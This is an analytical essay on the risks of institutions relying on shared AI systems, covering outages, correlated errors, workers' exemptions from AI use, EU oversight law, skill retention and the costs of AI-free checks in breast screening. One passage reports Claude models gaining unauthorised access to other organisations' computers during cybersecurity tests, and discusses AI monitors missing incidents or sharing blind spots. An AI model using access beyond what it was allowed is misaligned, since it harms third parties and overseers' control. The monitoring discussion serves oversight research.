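An institution that does all its work with AI may see no reason to keep the older software, the paper forms or the staff who knew how to use them. If the AI supplier then went bankrupt, a government cut off access, or an attacker disabled the service, work would pile up. The remaining staff couldn't do it without AI because they would have lost the skill or never learned it.

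The CrowdStrike outage is also the best precedent here. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that the outage disrupted at least 759 American hospitals. Researchers saw 1,098 services fail, 239 of which dealt directly with patients. Hospitals lost their tools without notice, as they might if an AI service failed.

But doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients during the CrowdStrike outage, and most only had to manage until their computers worked again. The loss of an AI service could last longer and affect people who had never done the work without it. CrowdStrike's failure was also an accident, whereas an attacker could choose the worst possible time, such as the middle of an epidemic.

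But an institution that loses one AI service may be able to switch to another. A second company's model is a poor check on the first because they share many errors, but it could be a very good replacement. Switching works best if only a few customers need to do it. If a company with half the market failed, its competitors would need to double their capacity to serve everyone.

### Reasons to expect less harm

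Financial crises happened long before people used AI chatbots, so keeping people who work without AI isn't enough to prevent institutions from failing together. Bankers read the same reports, copied successful rivals and feared being the only one to miss a profit. But the banks also shared a set of mathematical models, so the 2008 crisis also shows the risk of relying on the same tools.

A developer can also correct a fault in a shared model for everyone at once, though the repair isn't always simple. CrowdStrike withdrew its update quickly, but staff had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand. Decisions people made with a faulty model would also remain in place after the developer corrected it.

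A central safeguard that is quick to repair can still fail everywhere for most of a year if nobody notices the fault. Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help to prevent misuse of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the gap.

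Developers also replace their models often, which could prevent a slow error from building up. How much this helps depends on whether a new model has the old one's faults. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months. If each one has a 50% chance of keeping a particular fault, the fault will last a year on average. If the chance is 90%, because the models are trained on much of the same data, it will last five years on average. Each release can also introduce a new fault for everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's update did.

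AI monitors may be the best reason for optimism, since they can examine far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken about 380 people a full year. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

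An earlier, smaller search, which also used AI, had found only three incidents and missed a fourth from January. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, so an outside investigation helped expose the gap. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and it might share whatever blind spot had caused a problem.

The Hugging Face investigation had similar difficulties. Investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to help analyse the agents' activity. According to MINT Research, the model repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and was too confident. Some of the most important findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. But a few people could not have closely read all of the material, which included about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other records. The realistic choice is between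 AI monitoring with some human checks and leaving most of the material unread.

### Which of these dangers depend on mandates?

Institutions could fail together even if nobody required them to use AI. Investors copied one another's strategies voluntarily, and organisations can all choose the same popular software. Rules can make this more likely. Bank regulators had built Value at Risk into their requirements for how much capital banks must hold, which encouraged banks to measure risk in similar ways. A single employer's mandate matters much less than a regulator's, because other employers may choose different tools.

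Hidden aims don't depend on mandates either, nor does the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect competition to be the main cause of disempowerment, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. A mandate would make both more dangerous if it took away people's right to refuse an AI system's instructions, but abolishing the mandate wouldn't remove the competitive pressure.

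Mandates make more difference to slow errors. When people can choose, some will usually keep working without AI, and their results may eventually contradict everyone else's. A rule or default that covers every case removes that evidence. It only has this effect if some people would otherwise have worked without AI. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to do so, which suggests that isn't always the case.

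How well an institution copes with losing an AI service depends on whether it has kept another way of working. A mandate that only requires staff to use AI a set number of times a month leaves most of their skills and older systems in place. A company with no mandate could be in greater danger if it had let its last experienced staff leave because the AI was cheaper.

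## How can work without AI be kept available, and what does it cost?

A few workers have won permission to do their jobs without AI on grounds of conscience. An institution that wants independent checks can't rely on having such workers, so it has to organise the checks itself. The burden falls on its budget, its staff or the people it serves.

### Two workers who refused

In April 2026 Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, asked her employer to excuse her from using AI. Maus is a Unitarian Universalist and argued that AI's environmental and ethical harms conflicted with her faith. She consulted an employment lawyer and a minister to help make her case, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Her employer agreed in mid-May, and Gizmodo reports that she now writes and reviews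 her code by hand.

Her example helped persuade David Durman, who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky, to ask for the same thing. Durman, a humanist for about 30 years, accepts tools like autocorrect but objects to generative AI because people can hand their thinking and decisions over to it (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*). The American Humanist Association helped him apply in late August, and the university agreed on 25 September.

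Nobody had told Durman to use AI. The university encouraged staff to try it and had made Microsoft's Copilot available across campus, but it had no AI mandate. He applied for an exemption in case one came. The exemption only excuses him from personally using AI to do his work. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university can review the arrangement as the technology and his duties change.

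### When an employer may refuse

Both requests relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires American employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". The law also covers some moral convictions of people who don't believe in a god. For decades many courts let employers refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount.

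The US Supreme Court's *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) made it harder for employers to refuse religious accommodations. Gerald Groff, a Christian postal worker, had resigned after the postal service disciplined him for not working on Sundays. The court ruled unanimously that to refuse an accommodation, an employer must show that it would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular ...". Extra work for colleagues counts only if it harms the business, and hostility to a religion doesn't count. An employer must also consider other arrangements before refusing. The court sent Groff's case back to the lower courts to apply the new test.

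The hardship test takes account of an employer's size and type of business. A university with 33,000 employees can easily excuse one administrator from using Copilot, but a five-person software company that does most of its programming with AI might struggle to excuse an engineer. The hardship can also change over time. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) warns that an employer might reasonably grant an exemption now and refuse the same one a year later. The more useful AI becomes, the easier it will be for employers to prove hardship, so the legal protection may weaken as non-users become scarcer.

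Neither Maus's case nor Durman's sets a precedent, because both employers agreed and no court had to rule (Nugent, 2026, *The right to not use AI at work*). The nearest thing to a test came in 2015, when a federal jury in West Virginia found against a coal company that had refused to accommodate an evangelical Christian. The worker believed that the company's attendance scanner, which read employees' hands, would leave him with the biblical "mark of the beast". The jury awarded $150,000 in damages, and the judge added lost pay, bringing the total to about $587,000. Disputes about AI may soon reach the courts too, since the federal agency that enforces Title VII made religious accommodation a priority in June 2026, according to the law firm FordHarrison.

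In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. An appeal tribunal held in *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009) that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. The belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty part of human life, and deserve respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. A conviction that people should always do their own moral reasoning might pass this test. The view that today's chatbots make too many mistakes probably wouldn't, because it depends on how well they currently perform.

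British employers have no separate duty to accommodate a belief. A worker would usually have to argue that a rule requiring AI puts people who share the belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer could then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as serving customers faster.

### Why exemptions don't provide a reliable check

These laws don't cover some of the objectors who would be most useful for catching errors. Osmonbekov notes that American regulators distinguish religious beliefs from personal preferences and from political or economic views. An accountant who refuses AI because it gets tax rules wrong is making a professional judgment, which the employer may overrule.

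Objectors are also unlikely to work where an institution needs them. If one employee in 1,000 obtained an exemption, and objectors were spread evenly, a department of 50 would have a 95% chance of having no objectors. A hospital could have an exempt payroll clerk but no radiologist who reads scans unaided. An exempt radiologist would help only if the hospital gave them scans that the AI had also read and compared the two readings.

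A worker exempted from using AI may still have to match the output of colleagues who use it. "Accommodating doesn't mean accepting lower productivity standards," a lawyer told HR Brew. Suppose people with AI review 60 files a day, while someone without it can review 40 carefully. If the employer expects 60 from everyone, the exempt worker has to rush, and their reviews become less useful as a check on their colleagues' reviews.

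In *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work*, Mehta (2026) reports that the American Humanist Association's communications director compared Durman's case to conscientious objection in wartime. The comparison also shows the limits of such exemptions, since an army that excuses a pacifist does so out of respect for conscience and doesn't expect better military decisions as a result. Still, an exemption keeps one more person practiced at working without AI, and if Durman continues to do his job well, his managers will know that someone can do it without AI.

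### A right to a human decision

Other laws protect the people a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

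A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. One change would have let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states left out the changes to Article 22, but the draft could change again before it becomes law.

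The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the same article, overseers should also be aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

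These duties don't apply yet. The EU agreed a new timetable in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

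Human oversight under the AI Act isn't the same as an independent check, because the overseer normally sees the system's answer first, as the radiologists in the automation-bias experiments did. The two people who verify a face match also start from the software's suggestion. They can judge it independently of each other, but neither would find the right person if the software had left that person out.

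A right to contest a decision also helps only people who know that something is wrong. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 loans, 5% of those applicants ask for a review, and a reviewer who can see the original score reverses 40% of the refusals reviewed. The bank then corrects 20 of its 1,000 mistakes. A patient whose tumour the AI missed wouldn't ask for a review, because they were told that no tumour was found.

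Some proposals would let people avoid the automated system from the start. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which was only guidance, said that people should be able to choose a human alternative where appropriate, and reach a person quickly if a system fails. Offering a human alternative would preserve some unaided work, since the institution would need staff for it. But the people who chose it would differ from those who didn't, and if few did, the institution would be tempted to let queues grow and leave the staff untrained.

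### Judging before the AI's answer appears

An institution can get an independent judgment from staff who use AI all day if they record their own view before they see the AI's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also reports that the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%, which weakens the case for keeping the radiologist.

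On average, then, having a human work with the AI added little. The best reason to keep a human is to catch the cancers the AI misses and to notice if the AI gets worse, and we can learn little about either from average results.

Judging a scan before seeing the AI's marks takes longer. At the speeds in the aneurysm experiment, a reader who did this and then needed 20 seconds to look at the marks would spend 199 seconds on each scan, 46% longer than with AI from the start. A hospital that bought AI to shorten its waiting list wouldn't accept the extra time for every patient, though it might for some.

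### Leaving AI out at random

The cheaper option is to select a small share of cases at random and have the software withhold its answer in each one until the person has recorded a judgment. The software then either reveals the answer or keeps it hidden, and this choice affects what the institution learns and who bears the cost.

If the AI's answer stays hidden, the institution can compare final outcomes with those of a group treated without AI, but some patients lose the benefit of the AI. If the software reveals its answer after the doctor has judged the case, the patient gets both opinions, and the institution still learns how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes. However, it can no longer tell what would have happened to those patients without AI, because the doctor may have changed the treatment after seeing the answer.

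In either case, the selection has to be random. If staff could choose which cases to do unaided, they would probably pick easy ones, much as developers in METR's study held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Staff also shouldn't know in advance that they will get help later with a difficult case, or they may put less effort into their first judgment. One way to prevent this is to score the first judgment separately and tell staff how they did.

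The best direct evidence for withholding AI at random is still a calculation, which suggested withholding pre-eclampsia risk scores in about 3% of pregnancies. Nobody has shown in a working hospital that an AI-free group led staff to find a fault they would otherwise have missed.

Institutions can also plant errors, much as airport security adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An employer could occasionally replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one, as long as the software reveals the change before anyone acts on it.

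In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describes how workers put less effort into checking an AI that is nearly always right, because they rarely find anything. Planted errors would help by giving them more to find. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a perfect checker finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes more than 33 hours, and an employer paying a bonus for each error found would have to make it 20 times larger to keep the work equally worthwhile. Planting three errors for every real one would cut the time between finds to about eight hours.

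### Regular practice

A person can judge a case unaided only if they still know how. Airlines faced this problem long before hospitals did, because autopilots fly most of a modern flight. After finding an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

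In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

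The study was small and didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that an employer should choose carefully what people practise. Checking an AI's work is mostly thinking, and a programmer who can still type correct code may no longer be able to work out why a large system is failing. The study also suggests that people may keep more of their skill if they pay attention while the automation is running, which doesn't reduce output.

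The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought it back in 2015, partly because an attacker might disable the satellites. A skilled navigator with a sextant can usually fix a position to within a mile or two, which is far less accurate than GPS. But the reading doesn't depend on GPS, so it can still expose a large GPS error.

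The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 shows that an independent method can fail to catch errors if people don't regularly use it. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the GPS unit began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot followed those estimates for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The bridge also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that didn't rely on satellites, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the officers hadn't regularly compared the Loran-C and GPS positions.

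Practice without AI can take little extra time. If radiologists read one scan in 20 without AI, at the speeds in the aneurysm experiment, their total reading time would rise by about 1.6%. The AI could still examine each of those scans afterwards, so that a reader who was out of practice wouldn't put the patient at risk. How much practice people need is unknown and probably differs between skills.

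The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task themselves before they may use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. The rule applies to experienced clinicians as well as new ones. Sam Amirfar, the executive behind it, compares it to making children learn multiplication before they use a calculator.

This rule deals with people who never learned the skill, whom regular practice can't help. It may do less for those who learned it long ago. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, enough to qualify under the rule, yet their unaided detection rate was lower after AI arrived. A hospital would need to repeat the test every year or two to know whether its staff could still work alone. The article reports no results for patients, so the case for the rule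 rests on common sense.

### Remedies that need no non-users

A second model is the most obvious alternative to a human checker. In Shi and colleagues' study of paid online workers, two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, while unaided people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's. At those correlations, if the first model misses 50 cases in every 1,000, an equally accurate second model would catch about 19 of them. An equally accurate unaided person would catch about 28, but one who missed 100 cases in every 1,000 would catch only about 18.

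So a second model may check work as well as a somewhat less accurate person, and it costs far less. The figures may differ in ordinary work. An institution could also use both, since the person and the second model wouldn't catch exactly the same cases.

Regulators could also encourage variety across an industry. Hedden and Raghavan mention a proposal to ban any one company or its algorithm from dominating a sector of hiring or lending. Such a ban would limit the damage from a fault in one product, but it would do much less about faults that several companies' models share. It might also force some employers to use a worse tool.

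A model that combines many doctors' judgments would reduce the number of people who need to work without AI. Some doctors would still have to form their own opinions so that the model could learn about new diseases and equipment.

Audits against outcomes work well where outcomes are known soon, and sometimes an institution can arrange that. A bank could lend to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Suppose it approves 500 of them for loans of £2,000 each, 30% default, and the bank loses half the money on those loans. The test costs £150,000 before interest, and it would reveal a group of good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, without any loan officer having to judge applications unaided. A hospital can't check for missed tumours this way, because it can't send healthy-looking patients for surgery just to find out whether they have one.

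Developers could also build AI to complement what people already see. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his colleagues studied hundreds of radiologists and found that access to an AI tool did not change their average performance, although the tool alone did better than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. According to Wharton Human AI Research, they also failed to account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information.

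A small calculation illustrates this second mistake. Suppose a mark is equally likely to be cancerous or harmless, and a faint shadow raises a radiologist's estimate of cancer to 60%. The AI sees the same shadow and also gives 60%. If the radiologist treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, the estimate rises to 69%, although both estimates are based on the same shadow.

Moehring suggests training an AI on information that the person doesn't have, such as earlier test results. The two together could then do better even if the AI alone were slightly less accurate. In the example of a human who misses 10% of cases and an AI that misses 5%, they both miss the same 38 cases in 1,000 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If a weaker AI misses 8%, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the person's, they both miss the same 16. The calculation assumes that the person forms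 an opinion before deferring to the AI, so this remedy works best when the person judges each case first. It also ignores false alarms, which a weaker AI might raise more often.

### What it would cost in breast screening

In MASAI, the Swedish trial that replaced most second readings with AI, Gommers and colleagues observed fewer interval cancers among women screened with AI. If that difference is real, keeping a group of 10,000 women screened without AI would mean about two more interval cancers in that group, roughly 18 instead of 16.

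The difference may not be real, since the trial's results are compatible with anything from about six more interval cancers among the 10,000 women to about three fewer. Screening would also find 14 fewer cancers in this group, 50 instead of 64. Not all of those 14 would have caused harm, so they can't just be added to the two extra interval cancers.

Double reading without AI also takes more of radiologists' time. Screening 10,000 women this way requires 20,000 readings, and AI would save about 8,800 of them. At about a minute each, those 8,800 readings take nearly 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, in a specialty that is already short of staff.

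Suppose a national programme screens a million women a year, 1% of them without AI. If an update to the AI raised interval cancers by 0.5 per 1,000, the other 990,000 women would have nearly 500 more a year. If screening the 1% without AI led to two extra interval cancers a year, it would still be worth doing if it gave even a 1% chance of ending such a fault a year sooner.

But with a group of 10,000 women a year, detecting that rise from interval cancers alone would take about seven years of screening at the sample size worked out earlier, plus up to two more years for the last cancers to appear. The software would have changed many times by then. The programme would learn faster from how often its radiologists find a cancer that the AI has scored as low-risk.

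The programme can serve that purpose without withholding the AI from anyone. Two radiologists could read each of the 10,000 mammograms first, and the software could then reveal its score and send any suspicious case for discussion. These women would get at least as much scrutiny as anyone else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI used in MASAI correctly identifies about half of interval cancers, so a third reading could in principle find up to nine of the 18 expected here, though specialists would dismiss some of the AI's warnings. The programme would still have to spend money and time on the 8,800 readings and the extra discussions.

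### Who should bear the cost

Sometimes an institution needs a group that gets no AI, for example to learn whether AI improves survival. Everyone benefits if the comparison exposes a fault, so it seems unfair for the same people to bear the risk every time. Choosing the group by lottery spreads the risk and gives the most reliable comparison. If a health system instead left AI out of clinics that couldn't afford it, poorer patients would bear the risk, and differences in wealth and equipment would distort the results.

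It is harder to say how much worse off the group without AI can fairly be. In breast screening, these women would still get double reading, which European guidelines recommend, and the evidence doesn't clearly show that they would have more interval cancers. Similar uncertainty justifies many trials. In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, inexperienced readers found only 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. A hospital that assigned patients to a junior doctor working without AI, without using AI to check the scans later, would knowingly put those patients in danger.

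Asking for consent respects people's wishes, but it can bias the comparison if those who agree are healthier or better educated than those who refuse. A programme could reduce this problem by asking everyone first and then holding the lottery only among those who agree. The results would then apply most directly to people like those who agreed. The programme could also set a limit in advance on how much worse the AI-free group may do before everyone gets AI, and have a committee outside the hospital check the results.

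Staff can also lose out if an employer makes them practise without AI but keeps the same targets, because they will do the practice in a hurry or in their own time. In the example of radiologists who read one scan in 20 unaided, the employer could avoid this by lowering their targets by about 1.6%.
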